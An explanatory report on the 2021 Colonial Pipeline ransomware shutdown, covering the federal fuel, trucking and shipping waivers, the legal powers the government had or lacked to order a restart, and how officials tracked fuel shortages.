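# Federal fuel waivers and supply measures during the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown

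## What did the Colonial Pipeline shutdown cut off?

The Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined fuel pipeline in the United States, carries gasoline, diesel, heating oil and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf of Mexico to the East Coast. Its owner, the Colonial Pipeline Company, shut it down for five days in May 2021 after a cyberattack, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of gasoline. The federal government relaxed rules on gasoline, trucking and shipping so that fuel could reach drivers by other means, but it did not take over the pipeline or order it back into service.

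Government action of that sort is called *managing consequences* here. It reduces the harm from an outage without directing the company whose system failed. The alternative is *controlling the operator*, which means ordering the company to stop, start or change what it runs. Private companies also run the most capable AI systems, so the 2021 shutdown is a useful test of how much a government can achieve in an emergency by managing consequences alone.

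The attackers infected Colonial's business computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial's chief executive, Blount (2021), said in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security* that the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution, to keep the malware from spreading to the separate network that controls the flow of fuel.

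### From refinery to filling station

Most of the gasoline that refineries make is blendstock, which is gasoline without its ethanol, according to *Gasoline explained* by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. Blendstock from a refinery in Pasadena, Texas, near Houston, enters Colonial's system at one of 18 injection points and travels on Line 1, the gasoline line. Line 2 carries diesel, jet fuel and heating oil. Both lines end at Greensboro, North Carolina, where the fuel goes into storage tanks. Some of it then goes to customers in the state, and the rest continues on Line 3 to New York Harbor or on Line 4 to central Maryland. Colonial Pipeline also counts 65 smaller "stub" lines that branch off to towns along the way.

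None of this fuel belongs to Colonial. The company moves it for others, and those customers choose where it comes off.

Gasoline leaves the pipeline at a terminal, whose tanks can hold up to 10 million gallons each, according to the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a trade group for refiners. Ethanol, usually about 10% of the finished volume, is added there as the gasoline is loaded into a tanker truck. According to EIA's *Where Does My Gasoline Come From?*, the truck holds up to 10,000 gallons in several compartments, one for each grade, and the driver empties them into a filling station's underground tanks.

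Trucks always carry fuel the last few miles, even when the pipeline is working, so the obvious substitute when the pipeline is shut down is a longer truck journey. Clean-air rules require different gasoline formulas in different areas and, in summer, gasoline that evaporates less readily, so a terminal may be able to get gasoline that it cannot legally sell.

### How much stopped

Colonial has about 5,500 miles of pipe and can carry 2.5 million barrels (105 million gallons) a day, according to EIA's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). AFPM put Colonial's share of the fuel consumed on the East Coast at about 45%. *Colonial Pipeline Hack Highlights Growing Energy Security Risks* (Pyziur and Pugliaresi, 2021) estimates that the East Coast uses almost 6 million barrels of petroleum products a day. At full capacity, Colonial would cover about 42% of that, which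 is close to AFPM's figure.

Colonial's staff kept some fuel moving during the shutdown by running some of the smaller lines by hand, using fuel already in tanks along the route. By the afternoon of 11 May they had delivered about 967,000 barrels to places such as Atlanta, Charlotte and Baltimore, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. At full capacity the system could have moved about 11 million barrels in that time, so customers received less than a tenth of what it can carry.

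There was enough fuel, and most refineries kept running, but they had no way to ship their output. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm told reporters on 11 May that "we have gasoline; we just have to get it to the right places".

### Why the Southeast was more exposed

No refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic states makes much transportation fuel, so the Southeast relies mainly on pipelines from the Gulf. Granholm said at the same briefing that the shutdown affected about 70% of supplies in North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee, Georgia and southern Virginia, and that other states on Colonial's route had more pipelines to draw on. The 70% is best taken as a rough measure, because the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm* (2021), gives no source for it, and her wording doesn't make clear whether it is an average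 over the five states or applies to each.

The region had a second pipeline, the Products (SE) Pipeline (formerly Plantation), which runs from the Gulf Coast to Washington, DC, and carries up to 720,000 barrels a day. But EIA's *Pipeline shutdown disrupts gasoline supply in the Southeast* (2016), written during an earlier Colonial outage, describes it as already running at or near full capacity, which left little room for Colonial's customers. Ports such as Savannah, Charleston, Wilmington and Norfolk could take limited deliveries by sea. Ships and barges moved about half a million barrels a day from the Gulf to the East Coast in 2014, mainly to Florida, according to EIA's *Pipelines, tankers, and barges convey transportation fuels from Gulf Coast* (2016). Florida gets almost all its fuel by barge and truck, so the shutdown threatened its supply less than its neighbours'.

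For inland markets, EIA could name no easy alternative except long-distance trucking. Line 1 alone can carry about 1.4 million barrels of gasoline a day, enough to fill nearly 6,000 of the largest tanker trucks, and each truck would have to drive much farther than usual.

The Northeast was better placed, mostly because its harbours can receive fuel from Europe and Canada. It also has refineries in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but EIA's *East Coast and Gulf Coast Transportation Fuels Markets* (2016) found that East Coast plants met only a fifth of the coast's consumption. Their capacity then fell from 1.2 million barrels a day in 2017 to 0.8 million by 2022, according to EIA's *Significant volumes of gasoline and distillate move from the Gulf Coast* (2022). Colonial also carries much less fuel to the Northeast than to Greensboro. Line 3, the only line that reaches New Jersey, has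 a capacity of 885,000 barrels a day in figures from S&P Global, compared with some 2.5 million on the two lines into Greensboro.

Gasoline stocks also differed by region. On 30 April, the Lower Atlantic, which runs from Virginia and West Virginia down to Florida, held 23.8 million barrels, 9% below its five-year average. New England and the Central Atlantic together held 40.8 million, 1% above theirs. Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021) reported from EIA data that by the morning of the attack a week later, the Lower Atlantic had 24.6 million barrels, still 7% below average, and the two northern regions had 40.0 million, about average.

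Two outages in 2016 give some idea of how long 24.6 million barrels would last. In September a leak closed Line 1 for twelve days, and in one week Lower Atlantic stocks fell from 28 million barrels to 22 million. That was twice the previous record fall, according to EIA's *Pipeline disruption leads to record gasoline stock changes in Southeast, Gulf Coast* (2016), even though Colonial was sending some gasoline up Line 2. Line 1 closed again on 31 October for about six days. Prices in the region barely moved, according to EIA's *Colonial Pipeline restarts Line 1, resumes gasoline shipments to U.S. Southeast* (2016), and stocks beforehand had been nearly 20% above average. A short outage need not do much damage, but in 2021 all four main lines stopped at once, and the region began with about 3 million barrels less than in either 2016 outage.

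### Why a restart does not refill stations at once

Fuel moves through the pipe at about 5 miles an hour. Stevenson (2021), in *Informer*, reported that a schedule for Colonial's customers listed 14 days and 16 hours for gasoline to travel the 1,600 miles from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and about 19 days for diesel and jet fuel. But Colonial's own guide lists 18 to 21 days for gasoline to travel from Pasadena to Linden, New Jersey, at 4 miles an hour.

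A stopped pipeline still holds fuel, so a station in Georgia does not have to wait for new fuel to arrive from Texas. Once pumping resumes, each terminal first receives the fuel just upstream of it. When Line 1 restarted on a Sunday in November 2016, Colonial expected gasoline to reach Charlotte within a day, Baltimore by Tuesday and Linden by Wednesday.

Several things slow the recovery after a restart. Crews bring an idle line up to speed gradually and check it in stages. Different fuels travel through the line in sequence, so the fuel nearest a terminal may not be the kind it has run out of. The lost volume is also hard to make up, because a line that usually runs nearly full has little room for a backlog. Between the morning of 7 May and the evening of 12 May, the system lost roughly 12 million barrels of capacity. Colonial had taken in 2 million barrels from refineries to prepare for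 the restart, but that is less than one day's flow.

After that, trucks have to restock filling stations one load at a time, while anxious drivers fill up more often than usual. Around 14 May, when the whole pipeline was running again, about 65% of North Carolina's stations had no gasoline, according to PBS's *White House press secretary Jen Psaki holds briefing*.

### Timeline, 7 May to 6 June 2021

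- 7 May: Just before 5 a.m. a Colonial employee found a ransom note on a business computer. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and by 6:10 had confirmed that the whole system had stopped.
- 8 May: Colonial announced the halt. President Biden ordered a government-wide response, and the Department of Energy took the lead because the incident affected energy supplies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021) explains.
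- 9 May: The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, eased its rules, including limits on driving hours, for trucks taking fuel to 17 states and the District of Columbia. FMCSA's *Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) set 8 June as the latest end date.
- 10 May: Colonial reported that it was running Line 4 by hand, for as long as the fuel in nearby tanks lasted. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator of pipeline safety, assisted, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US DOT considers Jones Act waivers to mitigate Colonial outage* (2021).
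- 11 May, fuel standards: The Environmental Protection Agency waived its summer limits on gasoline evaporation in the District of Columbia and parts of Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia, through 18 May. EPA (2021) announced this first fuel waiver. Late that day the agency issued a second, for twelve states and the District, through 31 May, as S&P Global's *US EPA expands emergency fuel waiver to 12 states* (2021) reported.
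- 11 May, transport: The Department of Transportation issued an order allowing overweight truck loads. Its Maritime Administration (MARAD) began a survey of American tankers and barges, and its railroad agency was asking rail operators whether they could carry fuel inland from the ports.
- By 11 May, the pipeline itself: PHMSA had told Colonial that it would not enforce certain staff-qualification rules during the emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the rates and service terms of interstate oil pipelines, stood ready to order priority for the neediest areas if a shipper asked. Both steps appear in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021).
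- 12 May: Colonial began its restart at about 5 p.m. The same day the Department of Homeland Security approved a first waiver of the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. It allowed one company to use a foreign-flagged tanker, as Schuler (2021) reported.
- 13 May: Colonial said that it had restarted the entire system and that deliveries had begun in every market. Homeland Security approved a Jones Act waiver for a second company.
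- 17 May: Colonial reported that it was moving fuel at normal levels.
- 28 May: The Environmental Protection Agency replaced its earlier waivers with a third and last one, through 6 June.
- 4 June: FMCSA extended the trucking relief for ten states to 18 June, in FMCSA's *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration 2021-002* (2021).
- 6 June: The last fuel waiver expired. Under the terms of EPA's *Third Fuel Waiver Concerning Conventional and Reformulated Gasoline* (2021), terminals and stations could go on selling the non-standard gasoline already in their tanks until it ran out.

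Most of the relief came late in the shutdown and continued long after it. The trucking relief arrived on the third day, the fuel waivers on the fifth, and the first Jones Act waiver on the day of the restart. The fuel waivers covered less than two days of the stoppage and more than three weeks of recovery. The pipeline needs two to three weeks to carry a barrel from one end to the other, which helps explain why the waivers lasted so long after the restart.

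## Who decided when the pipeline would restart, and could the government have ordered it?

Colonial decided when to restart the pipeline. Its control room had shut the pipeline down, and its chief executive chose to pay the ransom. Federal officials said publicly that restarting it was Colonial's job. Congress had not passed a law specifically for ordering a stopped oil pipeline to restart. The closest was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in the interest of national defence, but nobody tried to use it. A forced restart in the first days would also have been dangerous, because Colonial didn't yet know whether the attackers had reached the computers that control its pumps and valves.

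### What Colonial decided

The supervisor of Colonial's control room decided to shut down the pipeline about an hour after an employee found the ransom note. Blount credited the supervisor in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of the June 2021 hearing, though he also described it as a decision he shared with his employees. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone asked the government first. Colonial contacted the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. Soon after noon, the FBI held a call that included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies deal with cyberattacks.

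Colonial had stopped the whole system only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. At first it could not rule out a physical attack in addition to the digital one, so staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile system to look for damage, and the company added inspection flights. Crews also kept the idle line under pressure, reading the gauges by hand, so it would restart faster.

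On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate with the attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide. The next day, Colonial paid them 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI discourages ransom payments because they reward criminals. Blount said Colonial knew this, but he understood the choice to be "solely ours as a private company". The only firm limit he described was sanctions law. Paying a group on the Treasury's sanctions list could have been illegal, and he said those negotiating for Colonial checked the list repeatedly.

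Blount paid because he wanted every tool that might bring the pipeline back sooner. It's unclear how much the payment helped. The attackers' decryption key worked, in his words, "to some degree". Colonial also had good backups, but its consultants needed days to go through them. On the night he chose to negotiate, Blount didn't know how much of the network the attackers had locked. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin.

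Colonial also chose to run Line 4 and some smaller lines manually while the main lines were shut down. After one of her calls with the company, Granholm told reporters on 11 May that Colonial expected to be ready to decide on a full restart by the close of business the next day. Colonial kept to that timetable.

### How officials described their own role

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, told reporters at a White House briefing on 10 May that "Colonial is responsible for safely returning the pipeline to service." The government's role was to manage the consequences by analysing how the shutdown affected deliveries and finding ways to make up any shortfall. She also said there was no supply shortage yet.

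Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, said that Colonial had not asked for federal help in restoring its computers because it had hired private consultants and considered them adequate. Asked by a reporter whether that made it harder for the government to find out what was happening, she said the goal was to have support available for any company that wanted it. She said that paying a ransom, which Colonial had done two days earlier, was typically "a private-sector decision" and that the administration had offered no further advice.

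CISA could work with a victim only if the victim agreed, and Senator Rob Portman recalled at the hearing that its acting director doubted Colonial would have called the agency without the FBI. Blount disputed this. He said that Colonial knew on the first morning that the FBI would bring CISA in, and that the company let its main consultant, Mandiant, share its findings. Even by his account, the government depended on Colonial and its contractors to learn whether the pipeline's controls were clean, which was the most important thing an official would have needed to know before ordering a restart.

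On 12 May, with filling stations running dry, a reporter asked Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg whether the administration had discussed taking over the pipeline if the company could not restore it. "I've not heard anything along those lines," he replied, according to the White House transcript. He described the government as a partner giving technical support. He deferred to the company's announcements on timing but said PHMSA was in touch with Colonial to review its plans.

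His answer was about policy, and he gave no view on what the law allowed. The restart began about five hours later, so the administration never had to decide what to do about a company that could not or would not restart its pipeline. That limits what anyone can conclude from its restraint. Five days is a short time to wait for an operator that is working hard to reopen, and the administration might have answered differently in a third week without fuel.

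### What powers did the government have?

Several agencies could give Colonial orders of some kind. In the terms used here, all of these powers are ways of controlling the operator.

| Power | What it allows | Who can set it in motion | Use in the 2021 shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC priority order | Directs a pipeline to carry some shipments ahead of others | FERC itself, or anyone who petitions it | Ready, but never issued |
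| PHMSA corrective action order | Makes an operator fix a hazard, if need be by stopping the line | PHMSA | None over the attack |
| TSA security directive | Imposes security measures at once, without the usual public comment | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | None until late May |
| Defense Production Act order | Puts some orders ahead of others, or allocates goods, services and facilities | The president, or a department acting for the president | None |

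#### Deciding whose fuel goes first

Oil pipelines such as Colonial's are common carriers, so they must provide transport "upon reasonable request". When customers ask for more space than a line has, Colonial shares it out mainly according to how much each has shipped in the past (FERC, 2020). A pipeline cannot normally favour one customer because its need seems greater.

Under an exception in Section 1(15) of the Interstate Commerce Act, FERC can direct a pipeline to give certain shipments priority if it believes that an emergency in some part of the country needs immediate action. According to the White House, FERC was ready to use this power in 2021 if a shipper asked. FERC didn't have to wait for a request, because the statute also lets it act on its own initiative, but waiting was sensible because the shippers own the fuel and know where they could sell it.

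FERC first used its emergency authority under the Interstate Commerce Act in February 2014, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Uses Interstate Commerce Act Emergency Authority for First Time* (2014). A long cold spell had emptied propane tanks across the Midwest and Northeast, where many people heat their homes with propane. On 6 February the National Propane Gas Association, a trade group, filed its *Request for Emergency Relief and Expedited Consideration of Waiver of Proration Policy* (2014). It asked FERC to "allow, or if necessary direct" the pipeline company Enterprise TE Products to prioritize up to 75,000 barrels a day of propane from Texas.

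FERC gave the order the next day. It had invited comments on the petition until 11 February but opened a separate case and acted without waiting for them, according to its *Order Extending Priority Treatment* (2014). The first order lasted seven days. FERC's staff then brought the two sides together to seek a voluntary solution, according to an account published by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, and they agreed on one more week. FERC approved the extension on 11 February, and the priority ended on 21 February.

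So the power can take effect within a day, and the pipeline company may cooperate. But in 2014 Enterprise's pipeline was running. To make room for propane, Enterprise had to suspend 81,000 barrels a day of capacity reserved for shippers of diluent, a light liquid that producers mix with heavy crude oil to make it flow. FERC gave propane shippers priority over diluent shippers but did not increase the pipeline's capacity.

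While Colonial's main lines were stopped, there were few shipments to reorder apart from the fuel that Colonial was moving under manual control. Colonial said on 11 May that it was already giving priority to markets that were short of fuel or had no other supplier, and that it was consulting the Energy Department about which those were. A FERC order would have made this compulsory. It might have been more useful as a defence for Colonial against complaints from customers who lost out, because the Interstate Commerce Act forbids a carrier to give any customer an undue preference.

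FERC's power could have mattered more after 12 May, when fuel was flowing but North Carolina was still short. Even then, FERC could not have changed the sequence of fuels already in the pipe, and it issued no order. The next notable request came that July from a group of airlines and fuel companies that feared Reno, Nevada, would run short of jet fuel. FERC (2021) published their petition for priority on another company's pipeline, which was also operating.

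A customer probably could not have used the common-carrier duty to force a restart in time to matter. The duty covers reasonable requests, and Colonial could have argued that a request to ship through a system whose controls might be compromised was unreasonable. FERC also has less authority over oil pipelines than over natural gas pipelines. Unlike the owner of an interstate gas pipeline, the owner of an oil pipeline can abandon a service without FERC's approval. Because FERC cannot stop a company from closing an oil pipeline permanently, it has a weak claim to make a company reopen one on a particular day.

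#### Safety and security orders

PHMSA can order an operator to correct a hazard to life, property or the environment. The order can require inspection, testing or repair, and it can restrict or suspend the use of the line. If delay would likely cause serious harm, PHMSA can issue the order before holding the hearing.

PHMSA's predecessor used this power on Colonial on 31 July 1996, when it ordered immediate corrective action at two places in South Carolina and on certain pressure-control switches, and proposed a long-term programme of internal inspections, according to a later *Consent Order*. Such an order can keep a dangerous pipeline shut or limit its pressure until the owner repairs it. It would be odd to use one to open a pipeline that the owner had closed as a precaution, because a stopped line that holds its pressure is not the sort of hazard the law describes. PHMSA could therefore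 have delayed Colonial's restart much more easily than it could have brought it forward.

TSA is responsible for pipeline security. It can issue a security directive without the usual notice and comment when it decides that transport security needs immediate protection. In principle, TSA could have told Colonial to disconnect certain networks or change passwords before restarting. An order to deliver gasoline would have served supply rather than security. TSA had never issued a mandatory cybersecurity directive to pipelines before the attack, and it issued none while the pipeline was down.

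#### The Defense Production Act

The broadest power belonged to the president. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept certain orders and fill them before others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act's definition of national defence takes in the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, so a fuel emergency on the East Coast could well have qualified. The president has delegated its use for energy to the Energy Secretary. (The Biden administration later relied on the same act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.)

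Priority orders would not have restarted the pipeline. Under the Energy Department's rules, a company must not accept a priority order for a date it cannot meet, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. Colonial would have replied that it would ship the fuel when the pipeline was safe to run, as it was already telling everyone.

Allocation is a harder case. The rules allow for a directive requiring a company to take certain actions, and a determined government lawyer could have argued that restarting a pipeline is one. Colonial's lawyers could have answered that allocating a facility means dividing up its use, which is impossible when it has no capacity available. Past use of the act favours Colonial's reading. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, President Clinton and then President Bush used it, along with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to Pacific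 Gas and Electric, a utility close to bankruptcy. Those suppliers had gas and working pipelines but feared they would not be paid.

The act would not have authorized the takeover that the reporter asked Buttigieg about. It once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A president who seized the pipeline without a statute would have faced the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The government also had no spare workforce that knew how to run the pipeline, so federal managers would have had to rely on the same Colonial employees.

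#### Electricity is different

The Energy Department has much stronger powers over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order the generation and delivery of power in an emergency, on its own initiative or after a complaint. In February 2021, during the winter storm that blacked out much of Texas, it used that section at the grid operator's request to let power plants exceed their pollution limits. Much like a fuel waiver, the order removed an obstacle for companies that wanted to produce more. But the department can also use the section to override an owner's plans. In May 2025, a few days before the owner of a Michigan coal plant intended to close it, the department ordered the plant to stay available.

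In 2015, Congress added a power to respond to attacks on the electric grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary may order whatever emergency measures are needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. No president had declared such an emergency by the time of the Colonial attack.

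No equivalent power existed for gasoline. If the same ransomware had shut down a large electricity company, the Energy Department would have had a clear legal basis for ordering it to restore service. But an order would not have removed the intruder from the company's systems, so the question of whether they could be restarted safely would have remained. The Michigan plant was able to run and its owner had decided to stop, whereas Colonial wanted to run its pipeline but was not sure it could do so safely.

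### Would a forced restart have been safe?

In the first few days, the government could not have known whether ordering a restart was safe. Blount told the Senate committee that Colonial did not know on 7 May whether the attackers could change pressure or flow in the pipeline, and that it "probably did not know the answer to that for days". By the time he testified, Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had entered the control system, so an early restart might have gone well.

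A 1999 accident shows the danger of running a pipeline without reliable control computers. Controllers on the Olympic pipeline in Washington State were using computers that had become too slow to respond while pressure was building in the line. The pipe burst in Bellingham and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire and killed three young people. Investigators also found earlier damage to the pipe and a faulty valve, but no attacker was involved. Colonial's lines are far larger, and its operators had reason to suspect a more serious problem than slow computers.

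The case for ordering a restart would be stronger if Colonial had stayed shut for commercial reasons. A reporter at the 10 May briefing mentioned a theory that the company had stopped the pipeline because the attack left it unable to bill customers. If that was the reason, the pipeline itself was fit to run, and the government could have ordered it to reopen and let Colonial bill customers later.

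Blount's testimony offers some evidence against the billing theory. In the week of the hearing, almost four weeks after the restart, Colonial was only just bringing seven finance systems back into use, so it had evidently been able to ship fuel without them. He didn't say which systems they were, so billing may still have been one of several worries on the first morning. But Colonial seems unlikely to have stayed closed for long over invoices, since it earns its money by moving fuel and had paid a ransom to restart.

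The government would also have had little to gain from an order after the first few days. If the Energy Secretary had issued one on 11 May, after a day or two of legal work, Colonial might have restarted a day earlier. It might equally have lost time disputing the order, or skipped a check. An order would have been useful only if the operator was delaying unnecessarily, and the government would have needed its own assessment of the damage to know that.

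### The rules PHMSA agreed not to enforce

PHMSA helped with the restart without directing it. Operating a pipeline by hand takes more people than operating it by computer, because somebody has to be at the stations and valves. Federal rules require the operator to ensure that each person doing this work has the right training or has shown they can do it. New hires in certain jobs must pass a drug test before they start, and the operator must also test at random. These requirements are sound, but they could have kept capable people off the job because of missing paperwork.

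In a letter to Colonial on 9 May, *Notice to Colonial Pipeline* (2021), PHMSA promised not to take enforcement action for 14 days if the company broke its rules on worker qualifications or on pre-employment and random drug tests while responding to the attack. The rules themselves remained in force during this period, known legally as a stay of enforcement.

PHMSA limited the relief to cases where the attack had left Colonial short of resources. The company had to tell the agency's southern regional director if it could not comply and keep a record of each instance. It still had to use "trained, non-impaired workers". PHMSA could withdraw the relief if a significant safety problem arose, and every other pipeline safety rule continued to apply. PHMSA also repeated in its letter that Colonial remained responsible for running its system safely.

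This stay was the federal measure that most directly concerned the pipeline's operation, but it left every operating choice with Colonial, including whether to bring in extra people and whether to run a given line by hand or leave it shut. It is unclear how much the company relied on the stay. Buttigieg mentioned it on 12 May as a way to help emergency staff work the line manually, but he gave no numbers. The hand-run lines carried so little that the stay can't have added much fuel before the restart. It probably helped more by sparing managers a legal worry while they were making hard decisions.

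### Did Colonial prepare for running by hand?

On 5 May 2022, a year later, PHMSA issued Colonial a notice of probable violation, alleging that the company had not been ready for the manual work that the stay had made easier. It proposed penalties of $986,400. Its inspectors had examined Colonial's control-room procedures and records between January and November 2020, at four sites from Louisiana to New Jersey. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*, PHMSA told Colonial about the problems shortly after those inspections ended. Colonial therefore had roughly five months' warning before the attack.

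Most of the money, $846,300, was for one alleged violation. A federal rule on control rooms requires each operator to have, and regularly test, a plan for how its staff will communicate if they have to run the pipeline manually. PHMSA alleged that Colonial had not tested and verified such a plan at six locations between Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and Linden, New Jersey. In the agency's view, Colonial therefore had to improvise when it considered a manual restart. PHMSA argued that this risked damaging the pipeline and prolonging the shutdown, and made the fuel shortage worse.

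The law firm Vinson & Elkins, which advises energy companies, attacked this reasoning. Its *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* points out that the rule requires only a communication plan, not the ability to run a long and complicated pipeline without computers, which the firm doubted was even feasible. The firm also objected that PHMSA had ignored the safety benefit of stopping when an outsider might gain control of the system. A company that expects a fine for a long shutdown might keep pumping when it ought to stop.

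The firm is right about the incentive and the narrowness of the rule, but PHMSA's central allegation was also narrow. The agency said Colonial had failed to carry out the required test of a communication plan, which would be a violation whether or not a cyberattack occurred. The case that the missing tests prolonged the shutdown is much weaker. A well-rehearsed plan might have let Colonial run more of its smaller lines by hand, or run them sooner. But Colonial would still have had to determine whether the main control system was safe to switch back on, which took days.

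A Colonial spokesperson said that the notice was the first step in a longer regulatory process and that the company looked forward to resolving the matter with PHMSA. The company defended its performance, pointing to a safe restart within five days and to the lines it had run by hand before then. Such a notice is an accusation that the operator can contest, including by asking for a hearing, and the agency can reduce or drop the penalty in its final order. The $986,400 is therefore the penalty PHMSA proposed in 2022, not a final fine. The rule was still listed in August 2026 in the eCFR's *Control room management*, the government's online text of the regulation.

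### Mandatory security rules after the attack

The ransomware attackers got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary at the time, so no federal rule required Colonial to protect the account better.

TSA changed this in two steps. Its first directive, in late May 2021, required the owners of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks to CISA and to name a cybersecurity coordinator. They also had to compare their defences with TSA's recommendations and plan how to close the gaps. Less than two weeks later, Blount told the Senate committee that Colonial already complied in full. Portman noted that the directive still did not require companies to adopt any particular defence.

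The second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections against ransomware and a plan for recovering from an attack. Pipeline companies complained that some of the details did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to set required results and let each company choose how to achieve them. Under the revised directive, operators must separate their networks well enough that the control system can keep running safely when an attacker has compromised the business computers. If Colonial had been sure of that separation on 7 May, its control-room supervisor would have had much less reason to stop the pipeline.

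In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The requirement takes effect only once CISA finishes the detailed rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. Under such a rule, Neuberger would probably have known about Colonial's payment when she spoke to reporters on 10 May, but the company would still have decided whether to pay.

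TSA's cybersecurity directives for pipeline operators are emergency measures that lapse unless the agency renews them, which it has done about once a year. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways that would keep most of the same requirements. TSA had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025, so the pipeline requirements still depended on those renewals.

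## How did the government know where fuel was running short?

Federal officials tracked the fuel supply through several calls a day with Colonial, calls with state governments and fuel companies, a weekly survey of fuel stocks, and a phone app where drivers report empty filling stations. By 10 May they knew which cities depended most on Colonial and roughly when supplies there would run low. They knew much less about filling stations, which began to run out sooner than the government expected.

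### Why the Energy Department led

The Energy Department led because the shutdown threatened fuel supplies. According to its *NASEO/NEMA Petroleum Shortage Response Planning Workshop* (2019), slides for state officials, the department's role in such emergencies rests on the 2015 FAST Act, presidential directives about critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and the energy part of the national disaster plan.

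Sherwood-Randall and Brian Deese, who directed the National Economic Council, set up an emergency group on the night of 7 May. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) lists the group's members as the Energy Department, CISA, the FBI, PHMSA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and "other agencies". The members joined calls several times a day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House response to Colonial hack*. Sherwood-Randall had been deputy energy secretary under President Obama and had dealt with the Colonial pipeline before, which probably helped.

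Two parts of the Energy Department did most of the monitoring. Its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) tracks energy emergencies and coordinates the response, according to NEMA, the association of state emergency managers. The department also activated an emergency team, the Energy Response Organization, to analyse the effects of the shutdown and keep other agencies, states and industry informed.

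The other was EIA, whose staff asked state and local agencies how much fuel they had. They also tried to work out where shortfalls might develop and how those shortfalls would affect prices.

### One channel to Colonial

On the morning of the attack, Colonial had many agencies to call. Besides the FBI, it normally reports incidents to FERC, PHMSA, the Energy Department and others. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company could soon reach all of them through "one central briefing" run by the Energy Department. Every agency concerned with fuel supply or the restart could listen in. Colonial dealt with the FBI and CISA separately on the investigation.

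Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk led the calls, which took place several times a day. Blount's testimony implies that they began on 7 May, but Granholm said her department learned of the shutdown that night and the calls began over the weekend. If she was right, the FBI and CISA knew about the attack hours before the officials responsible for fuel supply did. The delay probably did little harm, since stations did not begin to run short for another three days.

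Blount called the single channel "extremely valuable" because a company under attack cannot get lost time back, and because agencies heard information they could act on immediately. He linked it to the changes that let truck drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. Blount had good reason to praise the government, since his company's shutdown had just left much of the Southeast short of gasoline, and he thanked nearly every agency involved. But his point about time is convincing, because a dozen agencies asking the same questions would have taken up the same few executives who were trying to restart the pipeline.

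Colonial could tell officials which lines were running and when the rest might restart, but not how much gasoline its customers had left. More than 250 shippers and about 270 storage terminals used the system, according to CISA's *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021).

Officials had to call others to find out where fuel was running short. Energy Department staff spoke to several governors' offices on 10 and 11 May, and Turk held a conference call with the governors of 14 states on 11 May, according to the White House. The Transportation Department was in regular contact with retailers. The Energy Department also held calls with oil and gas companies, including on the morning of 10 May, but officials described those calls mainly as a way to help the companies protect themselves from the same ransomware.

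### Which information was up to date?

| Source | What officials could learn from it | How often it came | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with Colonial | Which lines were running and when others might restart | Several times a day | Customers' stocks and filling stations |
| Calls with states and retailers | Local shortages and emergency measures | Often, but on no fixed schedule | A consistent count that officials could compare across states |
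| Energy Department situation reports | Ships and barges bringing fuel | Apparently daily | Most of what happened after the fuel came ashore |
| EIA's stock survey | Gasoline stocks by region | Weekly, five days in arrears | Individual cities and filling stations |
| GasBuddy | Share of stations without gasoline, by state | Several times a day | Terminal stocks, and stations that nobody reported on |

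Official statistics were the slowest source. EIA publishes its stock survey each Wednesday, with figures for the previous Friday. On 11 May its newest figures were for 30 April, a week before the attack, as EIA acknowledged at the time. The 12 May release gave stocks as of the morning of 7 May, just before the shutdown could have affected them. The first figures to include any effect of the shutdown were due on 19 May, a week after Colonial began its restart.

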